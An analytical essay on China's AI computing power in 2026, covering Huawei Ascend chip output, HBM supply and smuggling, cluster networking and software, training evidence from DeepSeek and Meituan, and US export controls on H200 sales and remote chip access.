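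But CXMT's yields were probably worse earlier in the year, when it processed most of those wafers. And 1.4 million stacks would count as volume production, which Tom's Hardware says no Chinese company has achieved. The 950DT has been available on Huawei's cloud since August, so Huawei has found suitable memory, but more of it may be smuggled than Epoch assumes. If CXMT and XMC supplied only half of Epoch's estimate, the gap using Chinese HBM alone would be nearly 400 times. Huawei's total output would fall by only about 7%, because most of its chips don't use Chinese HBM.

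The allocation matters more in 2027, when the stockpile is gone. Huawei would need about 3.4 times as much Chinese HBM just to replace the HBM used in the 2026 910Cs. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it would get about 3.6 times as much if yields stayed constant. Its HBM supply would therefore barely grow unless CXMT improved its yields or smuggling increased.

Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus everything XMC makes. T-Head and Cambricon are already testing CXMT's newest memory, so Huawei may get less. With 50% of CXMT's output in 2028, Huawei would trail Nvidia by a factor of about 125 instead of 100. But other Chinese chip designers would use the rest, so a smaller share would affect Huawei much more than China as a whole.

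The smuggling estimate is the weakest. Epoch converts CoAsia's and Faraday's unusual revenue into HBM at $15 per gigabyte, or $360 for a 24-gigabyte stack, which fits the 2025 price of a few hundred dollars. At $4,000 a stack, or about $167 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory. But the distributors may not receive the full street price, and their accounts don't include memory smuggled by others.

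South Korean officials had found about $560 million in trade violations by May 2026, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*. About a third of that, or $190 million, involved strategic goods, which is close to what the smuggled memory Epoch estimates for 2026 would cost at $15 per gigabyte. But the category includes goods other than HBM, and officials don't catch everything, so the customs figures don't settle how much HBM is smuggled.

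None of these errors would bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion at Epoch's low price.

### SemiAnalysis's forecast a year later

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that a lack of HBM would force Huawei to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. The table compares their forecast with Epoch's estimates and later reporting.

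| Forecast of September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| China runs short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 | Huawei probably began 2026 with enough for at least 280,000 910Cs |
| CXMT makes about 2 million stacks in 2026 | About 1.4 million on Epoch's figures, possibly far fewer |
| CXMT's HBM is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends | About 240,000, but each uses half as many stacks as a 910C |
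| CXMT probably makes HBM3E in 2026 | Limited production planned for the end of the year |
| Huawei can't make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | About 990,000 without any foreign HBM, three quarters of them 950PRs |

Patel and colleagues were right about the shortage of high-bandwidth memory but wrong about its effect on the number of chips. Huawei's production nearly doubled, if Epoch's estimate is correct. They had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. They didn't foresee that Huawei would design a chip around slower memory and sell it for processing prompts.

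The forecast looks more accurate if it is limited to chips with HBM. Epoch's estimates imply about 750,000 of these chips in 2026, slightly fewer than the 800,000 Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. Well over half of the 2026 chips use foreign memory.

Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but this is doubtful. At the defect density Epoch assumes for SMIC, the logic dies for that many chips would take about 44,000 wafers a month, even if none failed in packaging. That is more than twice Nikkei's estimate for all of China's advanced production. With unlimited HBM, Huawei would make many more chips but would soon run short of logic dies.

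### Did the scenarios mention memory?

*AI 2027* considered memory, but not mainly as a limit on China. Dean used memory to estimate world production, and the AI Futures Project's essay on why America wins mentioned CXMT's memory only as a possible source of inefficiency. The essay's explanation for low Chinese output focused on SMIC and the lack of EUV machines. Aschenbrenner's more optimistic view also rested on logic dies.

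The essay's forecast that Chinese chips would come too late to matter by 2027 has held up partly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it didn't emphasise. The shortage also affects how long the forecast is likely to stay right, because CXMT can increase its HBM output with more wafers and better stacking, neither of which requires EUV. China could therefore produce many more AI chips by 2028 or 2029 while SMIC still has no EUV machines, although each chip would remain much weaker than Nvidia's.

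## Can many weaker chips train a frontier model?

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them so that they work like one large computer. This already works for running finished models, but there is much less evidence that it works for training a frontier model, and DeepSeek reportedly tried that once and failed.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the network partly determines how much of their rated speed a developer gets.

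### From 72 chips to 8,192

Chip companies connect a limited number of chips with their fastest network, then link these groups with a slower one. Nvidia's usual group is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend 910Cs over 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. The table uses Epoch AI's bandwidth figures, which count data going in one direction. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second for the 950 because it counts both directions.

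| System | Chips | Data each chip can send | Can all chips send at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia rack, Blackwell | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia rack, Rubin | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |

Huawei's paper on CloudMatrix gives 196 gigabytes a second for each of the 910C's two dies, which agrees with the table. CloudMatrix has a nominal speed of 288 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a rack of Nvidia B200s. Huawei uses over five times as many chips to get 1.6 times the computing power.

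To see why the SuperPoD can't run all its connections at full speed, suppose that every chip in one half of a system sends data to the other half at once. The network between the halves then has to carry

*Nvidia Blackwell rack: 36 × 0.9 ≈ 32 terabytes a second*

*CloudMatrix 384: 192 × 0.4 ≈ 77 terabytes a second*

*Atlas 950 SuperPoD: 4,096 × 1.0 ≈ 4,100 terabytes a second*

The SuperPoD would need more than 50 times CloudMatrix's capacity, and so many more switches, ports and optical modules, all of which use power and sometimes fail. Huawei instead connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but distant chips share theirs with many others, so the 1 terabyte a second is only the rate at which a chip can put data into the network.

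Nvidia's network also slows down, but at a different point. Between racks, each Nvidia chip gets only about 0.1 terabytes a second, a ninth of its speed within a rack. Distant chips in a SuperPoD would beat that even at a fifth of their rated speed, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to check how fast they actually run. Nvidia also needs to send less data between racks, because about 1,200 B300s in 17 racks match the 4-bit performance of a full SuperPoD.

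The full system is still mostly a design. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) says it can perform 2 quintillion 4-bit operations a second, but that is the performance of only 1,024 Ascend 950s. ServerNews reports that a cluster Huawei opened in Shanghai in September also holds up to 1,024 chips. A system with 1,024 Ascend 950s has about the same 4-bit performance as two racks of B300s.

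### Power and breakdowns

Tech Buzz China estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems would draw 23 megawatts. That is about 550 kilowatts per system, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Some of that power goes to the optical links between racks. The 72 chips in Nvidia's system are close enough together to be linked with copper.

Huawei's plans for its next generation suggest how much power the optics use. According to Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* (2026), the company says new optical units in its 4,096-chip Atlas 960E will replace about 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That saving is as much as a whole CloudMatrix draws.

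Tech Buzz China estimates that Huawei's newer 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's racks, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much. If that is right, running models on Huawei's latest systems takes more chips and floor space than on Nvidia's, but not much more electricity.

Breakdowns matter more for training, because one failed chip can stop thousands of others. ChinaTechNews reports that a system of 1,000 chips has a hardware failure every 300 hours on average. If failures are independent, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have one every six hours. Huawei says its Atlas 950 cloud service can recover within 10 minutes and keep a training run stable for 40 days, according to City News Service's *Huawei's Latest AI Cluster Service Open For Global Consumers*. At ChinaTechNews's rate, even a system of 1,000 chips would have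 about three failures in 40 days, so "stable" presumably means that training resumes after each failure.

At 50,000 chips, a 10-minute stop every six hours would take up less than 3% of the time, and the run would also lose the work done since the last saved copy of the model. That is tolerable if the recovery system works as well on 50,000 chips as Huawei says it does on smaller clusters.

### Work that suits a large system

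Many current models are mixtures of experts. They consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. The model doesn't fit on a server with eight 910Cs, which has only 1 terabyte of high-bandwidth memory. It takes up about 4 gigabytes per chip when spread across a CloudMatrix, leaving most of the memory for users' conversations.

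Each chip then holds fewer experts and has less to read for every token. The chips have to exchange many more messages, but the messages are tiny. Epoch AI cites Huawei's claim that 96% of them are two bytes long. Speed depends mainly on how quickly a chip can send and receive messages, so the low bandwidth of Huawei's links matters less.

Another advantage of generating text is that one user's request doesn't depend on another's. A company can therefore run many separate copies of a model, and the whole cluster rarely needs to work together.

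The design is poorly suited to work in which distant chips exchange large amounts of data at the same time, and training can involve a lot of that. Engineers can keep much of the traffic between experts inside a rack or pod, but the chips must also combine their model updates across the entire cluster, and a slow chip delays the rest.

Experts who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026 expressed somewhat different views of the SuperPoD in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of Asia Society essays (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Paul Triolo expects it to be especially useful for training mixture-of-experts models and for running models at high volume. Alvin Wang Graylin thinks connecting more chips is an expensive but workable way to speed up training and does much less to lower the cost of each token.

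DeepSeek seems to prefer smaller groups of chips. It is working with Huawei to optimise a system of 128 Ascend 950s, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). With 950DTs, that system would have about 18 terabytes of memory, nearly as much as an Nvidia rack of 72 B300s. It would also avoid most of the SuperPoD's long-distance traffic.

### CANN and CUDA

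A fast network is little use if the software can't divide the work well among the chips. Nvidia's CUDA includes compilers and large libraries of finely tuned routines, and most AI researchers already know it. Huawei has offered its equivalent, CANN, since 2018, but Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

Part of the problem was that earlier Ascend chips were built for a style of programming in which one instruction acts on a whole row of numbers. That style uses silicon efficiently, but it is hard to program in and doesn't work with code written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds hardware for the style used by Nvidia's CUDA, in which a programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs many threads at once. Developers still have to adapt their code, but they have to rethink less of it.

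DeepSeek is now doing some of this work itself. On 30 September 2026 it published Ascend versions of the libraries it had already released for Nvidia chips, including one for multiplying matrices and one for communication between chips. The matrix library keeps the same programming interface, so developers can use it in much the same way on Ascend and Nvidia chips. DeepSeek says that under some conditions the library reaches 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

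That is impressive, but it measures a single operation. Huawei reported that a training run it had tuned itself, on about 6,000 older Ascend chips, reached around 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. The chips spent the rest of the time on communication, moving data in memory and other work. CANN therefore has more to gain from better coordination between chips than from faster matrix multiplication.

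Epoch AI thinks the gap could shrink quickly. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI companies kept finding its weak points, and export controls are pushing Chinese developers to do the same for Huawei. DeepSeek's libraries are an early example, though Epoch says the process is still in its infancy.

### Four Ascends for one Blackwell?

The four-to-one ratio comes from a leaked transcript of remarks to investors by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and described the company's own allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China estimated separate ratios for different kinds of work.

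| Comparison | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Arithmetic | About 5 |
| Running models | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training | 8 to 10 |

The figure for running models has some independent support. DeepSeek measured a 950DT at 30% to 40% of a B200's speed, so it takes 2.5 to 3.3 of them to match one B200. Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable, even slightly cautious, for the work DeepSeek mostly does on Ascends.

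It is much too generous for training. Nvidia's chip has five times the arithmetic performance, and Tech Buzz China expects Ascend clusters to lose more of their performance to communication, failures and restarts. A ratio of 8 to 10 Ascend chips per GB300 implies that Ascend clusters get only 50% to 60% as much useful training per unit of theoretical speed as Nvidia's do. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are worth 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s for training. These are estimates from a model, and nobody has published a direct comparison of large training runs.

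### What developers have actually trained on Ascend

Press reports often use "training" for two different jobs. In pre-training, a developer builds a model from trillions of tokens of text, and the whole cluster has to work together for weeks. Post-training then improves that model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is largely generating answers and scoring them, so much of it resembles running a model. Huawei's chips can therefore be good for running models and post-training without being ready for pre-training.

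| Model | Work done on Ascend | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1, early 2025 | Running | Strong: customers could use the service |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | Pre-training | Moderate: Huawei's own report |
| DeepSeek R2 | Failed training attempt | Moderate to weak: second-hand accounts |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Running; possibly some training | Strong for running, weak for training |
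| Meituan's LongCat 2.0, June 2026 | Pre-training, probably on Ascend | Moderate: detailed company account, not verified |
| A version of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, by July 2026 | Training, stage not given | Weak: one expert's statement |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, autumn 2026 | Post-training by institutes in Shenzhen | Moderate: reported by the press, with Huawei involved |
| DeepSeek V5 | Planned pre-training | Weak: unnamed industry sources |

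Huawei has been able to run DeepSeek's models since early 2025. The Chinese news agency Cailianshe's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) cites a book that says the two companies installed and tested more than 3,000 Ascends over three days of the Lunar New Year holiday.

Pre-training went less well. Huawei's Pangu run showed that a company could train a large model on thousands of Ascends, but Huawei designed the chips, the software and the model, so it was in the best position to make them work together. DeepSeek lacked that advantage. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run for R2 on Ascends even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. That attempt used older chips and software, so it is better evidence about CANN at the time than about the 950.

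After DeepSeek released V4, Huawei announced that its whole range of large systems supported the model. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used some Ascends in training, but Huawei didn't say for which stage. More is known about the post-training in Shenzhen, where a team adjusted all of V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters on 910Cs. Cailianshe points out that this didn't include pre-training.

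### Has Meituan already done it?

The best evidence for large-scale pre-training on Chinese-designed chips comes from Meituan, known mainly for food delivery. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of 48 billion per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens.

Tech Buzz China checked whether this was possible. A common approximation puts the work at six operations for every active parameter and training token:

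*6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations*

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and suggests the 64-gigabyte 910B or something similar. Training would take about 1 million chip-days on 910Bs running at 30% of their theoretical speed. If the cluster made progress 60% of the time, it would take 1.7 million chip-days, or roughly a month on 50,000 chips.

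The claim is therefore plausible. Meituan also says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model because of a training problem, which would be a good result for any cluster of that size. But it hasn't published how long the run took, how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed.

LongCat is also weaker evidence for Chinese manufacturing than it looks. If Meituan used 910Bs, many of them may contain logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. And LongCat isn't a frontier model. It scores close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, in third-party tests.

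At WAIC a month later, people working in Chinese AI repeatedly told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". He concluded that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class hardware accessed through partners abroad. These conference sources are unnamed, but they had little reason to understate Chinese chips to an American visitor. Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to start with smaller jobs on the 950 and move major pre-training runs to it only after it had proved reliable, or if they could no longer count on Nvidia.

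### DeepSeek's 160,000 chips

Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. According to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, which summarises the report, DeepSeek wanted the chips for running models and wasn't planning to train on them. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* notes that neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the order.

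The order is half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has other customers, so delivery could take more than a year. The finished cluster would have the arithmetic performance of about 82,000 H100s. By Tech Buzz China's ratios, it would match around 50,000 GB300s for running models but only 16,000 to 20,000 for training.

Two months later the plan seemed to have changed. On 3 November, Cailianshe cited several people in the industry as saying that DeepSeek intended to pre-train V5 on Ascends. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the 950 would be the main training hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits the story to STAR Market Daily, which published its article on Cailianshe's website. The coverage probably comes from one set of unnamed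 sources, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

The September and November reports could both be right. DeepSeek may have changed its mind after finishing its Ascend libraries, or it may plan to train V5 on chips outside Inner Mongolia. Chinese companies also have a new reason to train in China, since ServerNews mentions a new ban on their remote access to AI chips.

### Would DeepSeek have enough chips?

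Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large V5 will be. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier model, is a useful comparison. Tech Buzz China estimates that its pre-training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than twice LongCat's. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it used, so Tech Buzz China assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as Meituan.

| Cluster | Time for a run the size of Kimi K3's |
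|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | About 5 days |

DeepSeek could therefore pre-train a model of this size with about a third of the chips it has reportedly ordered. But the final run may be only a fifth of the computing work, because developers also test designs and data on smaller models and do post-training. At that rate, all the work would take 50,000 chips about eight months (five times 49 days), and DeepSeek could not use those chips to serve paying customers during that time.

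Larger models would soon become a problem. According to McGuire, the largest training runs each year use 4.2 times as much computing power as those of the year before. If V5 exceeded Kimi K3 by the same factor, the final run alone would take almost seven months on 50,000 chips. DeepSeek could shorten the run by using more chips, but then more of them would fail and more data would have to cross the slower parts of the network.

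### What a successful V5 run would show

If DeepSeek pre-trained V5 on Ascend 950s and the model was competitive, the R2 failure would no longer be a good guide to Huawei's hardware. A leading Chinese developer would have shown that the chips, the network and CANN can support a long run on a demanding model. The model would also be better evidence than LongCat of what Chinese manufacturers can do, because SMIC makes logic dies for the 950. Other developers could probably do the same more easily, especially if DeepSeek published its training software as it has published its libraries.

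A developer can make up for a ten-to-one disadvantage with more chips and more time, so a good DeepSeek model trained on Ascends wouldn't show that the chips are close to Nvidia's. Users couldn't tell from the model which chips had trained it. To judge the hardware, outsiders would need to know how many chips DeepSeek used, for how many days, and what share of their theoretical speed it got. A share well above Pangu's 30% on tens of thousands of chips would be a real advance.

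DeepSeek might also have used Nvidia chips for earlier experiments or to generate training data. If so, V5 would show that Ascends can handle the final run, but not that China can develop such a model without Nvidia. The memory in the 950DTs could also be South Korean.

One success also wouldn't mean that China has enough chips. If Huawei gives DeepSeek half a year's output of its best chip, everyone else has to share the rest. The scenarios' case for an American lead depends mainly on how much computing power China has, and only a little on whether Ascends can train a large model at all.

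A failure would also be hard to interpret. DeepSeek might return to Nvidia because CANN still isn't good enough or because Huawei delivered the chips late. Only the first reason would show that many weaker chips can't yet train a frontier model.

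## How much computing power China has, and how far its models lag

Chinese developers use Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. Some of the Nvidia chips are bought legally, some are smuggled into China, and many are rented in data centres abroad. Two of the scenario claims depend on this whole supply: that China has 12% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and that its best models stay 3 to 6 months behind American ones.

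### Adding up the sources

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies own or can use. The last column of the table shows each of its estimates as a share of the world total it used, Epoch AI's 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
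| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2.3% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 4.5% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 5.1% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 14% |

On these figures, China used about 14% of the world's AI computing power, but only about 9% of the world's total was inside its borders. Dean's forecast counts chips that Chinese companies use abroad, so it should be compared with the 14%, and the two are close. The AI Futures Project's 15% is harder to compare, because the group checked it against a survey of where AI supercomputers are located.

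China's share also depends on the date of the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of just over 15 million in January. Dividing ChinaTalk's count by that total gives China a 19% share, but this is an overstatement because ChinaTalk's count includes later chips.

Legal purchases look small partly because they are counted in H100 equivalents, which are based on arithmetic performance. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, which has unusually fast memory but only roughly 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance, so those chips count as 224,000 H100s. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 may be better than an H100 at running models. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would be 4.1 million. Other countries' chips with fast memory would also need a higher rating, however, so China's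 share would rise much less than its total.

In a companion article with the same title, ChinaTalk started from what China's AI services need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The article estimates that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for training and running models, then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are operating at a given moment:

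*558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million*

The author considers anything from 10% to 30% reasonable, which would give totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

### How much has China smuggled?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch averaged two simulations. The first uses indictments and news investigations that describe chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and gives about 530,000 after allowing for false allegations and undetected cases. The second uses reporting on the number of sellers in China's grey market and the size of their deals, and gives about 700,000. The combined median is closer to 700,000 because both simulations allow for a small chance of very large totals.

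Known allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, reporters found far fewer chips in the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, than the company had imported. Courts haven't tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

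The estimate of smuggled chips depends most on the detection rate. Epoch's median assumption is that investigators find 25% of the smuggled chips, but it considers 10% and 80% possible. The same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

Trade records give some support to Epoch AI's median estimate. Its *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, so this one route would account for more than a quarter of the median. Public tenders show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying just 56 restricted Nvidia chips in seven months.

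Using Epoch's estimate of 660,000 instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 raises the total to about 3.05 million, or 15% of the world's computing power. On that estimate, a third of the hardware inside China was smuggled.

### From the H20 to the H200

The US has changed its policy on legal chip sales to China several times since Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 rules. It began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relaxed that requirement in July, but China then restricted imports.

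In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use, and each chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

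Beijing let in very few of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Information had reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000, and that officials wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for running models.

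That policy puts H200s where Ascends are weakest. It also suggests that Chinese officials don't think domestic chips can replace Nvidia's in training yet, although they are willing to leave a lot of computing power in warehouses to protect Huawei's market. Because of the shortage, a server with eight H200s cost Chinese companies more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market by the end of October, three times as much as a year earlier.

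On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s or other licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the previous quarter. Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of these exports, had lost his job as chief executive the week before the announcement.

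### Did H200s supply 60% of China's new computing power?

A forecast published online before the summer predicted that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s in 2026. Legally imported H200s would make up about 60% of this and Huawei's Ascends about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, this is 800,000 H100-equivalents, including 480,000 H200s.

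The number of H200s that arrived was probably closer to 100,000. Hopper chips in Epoch's smuggling cases had a list price of about $25,000, and at that price Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter would equal 96,000 chips. Ten approved buyers with 10,000 chips each would have 100,000 in total. Neither calculation is precise, and the sales figure may include chips still in Hong Kong. The whole Hong Kong stockpile would be worth $15 billion at the same price, six times the quarter's sales, so most of it must have been sold earlier or not yet booked as revenue.

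| Source | Forecast for 2026 | Rough estimate in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200s | 480,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's Ascends | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese designers' chips | Not given separately | 170,000 |
| Smuggled and illegally made chips | 120,000 | 480,000, if smuggling continued at Epoch's 2025 rate |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 800,000 | 1.6 million |

The estimate of 170,000 H100-equivalents for other designers assumes that they sell about 1 million chips in 2026, as IDC's figures suggest, and that each chip averages 0.17 of an H100, as in ChinaTalk's data. That average is far below the one for Ascend chips.

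H200s therefore supplied about 6% of the new computing power in China, or 9% excluding smuggled chips. If Beijing had admitted all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, the share would still have been only 31% to 40%. The forecast was wrong about Beijing, and it also underestimated Huawei's output by a factor of about four. In the forecast, a shortage of HBM held Huawei back, but more than 40% of Huawei's computing power for 2026 comes from the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM.

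Nvidia can still sell China weaker chips. CNA cites a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Even if each card had only a fifth of an H100's computing power, 3 million cards would add 600,000 H100-equivalents.

### Renting chips abroad

Rented capacity is probably the largest of the four sources and certainly the least well known. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers don't publish the figure. ChinaTalk asked the four big American providers, and none would disclose it. Its estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents is based on known projects, above all a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones.

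ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay doesn't seem like much of an obstacle, since the chips that have to communicate quickly with one another can all be in the same Malaysian data centre, even if the engineers are in Beijing. One reader of the article suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were a bigger barrier.

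The business grew because American rules seemed to allow it. The October 2023 controls barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule didn't say whether renting out a chip's computing power counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of AI chips.

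BIS closed the route in November 2026 to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). It now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit equals roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore,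 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent.

The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance, whose products rely on recommendations, might keep a lot of foreign computing capacity under this exemption. An inspector would have trouble telling from outside what a chip was computing.

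The bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 per B300, that is 1.1 million to 1.55 million chips, or about 3 million to 4 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies may therefore have been about to rent more new computing power in one year than they had from all sources at the end of 2025. These figures are an upper estimate of what Chinese companies would have rented, because some of the lost sales would involve other customers in the five newly restricted countries.

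Nvidia says the rule won't reduce its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If American companies are among them, they gain computing power as China loses it.

### China's share in late 2026

ChinaTalk's 14% describes the situation around the end of 2025. China's share has probably fallen since then.

A government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate put China's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, where an exaflop is a quintillion operations a second. 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that a speaker at a Chinese conference gave 2,592 exaflops for the end of September 2026. Neither report gives the number format. If the figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 1 quadrillion operations a second, they equal about 1.6 million and 2.6 million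 H100s. The first is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for hardware inside China. If the figures are for 8-bit arithmetic, both H100 counts would be half as large.

The world's total grew much faster. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that peak computing power rose 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become about 41 million nine months later:

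*end of 2025: 1.6 ÷ 20 = 8%*

*end of September 2026: 2.6 ÷ 41 ≈ 6%*

Two other calculations give similar results. Nvidia's 2026 output, plus an allowance for Google's chips, is about 31 million H100-equivalents, and the 1.6 million in the table of new Chinese supply is about 5% of that. The second calculation updates the AI Futures Project's comparison of American and Chinese spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites projections for 2026 of $764 billion in capital spending by five American companies, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for four Chinese ones. If computing power still costs Chinese companies 60% more, as the AI Futures Project assumed, the American companies would add 12 times as much computing power (7.5 × 1.6).

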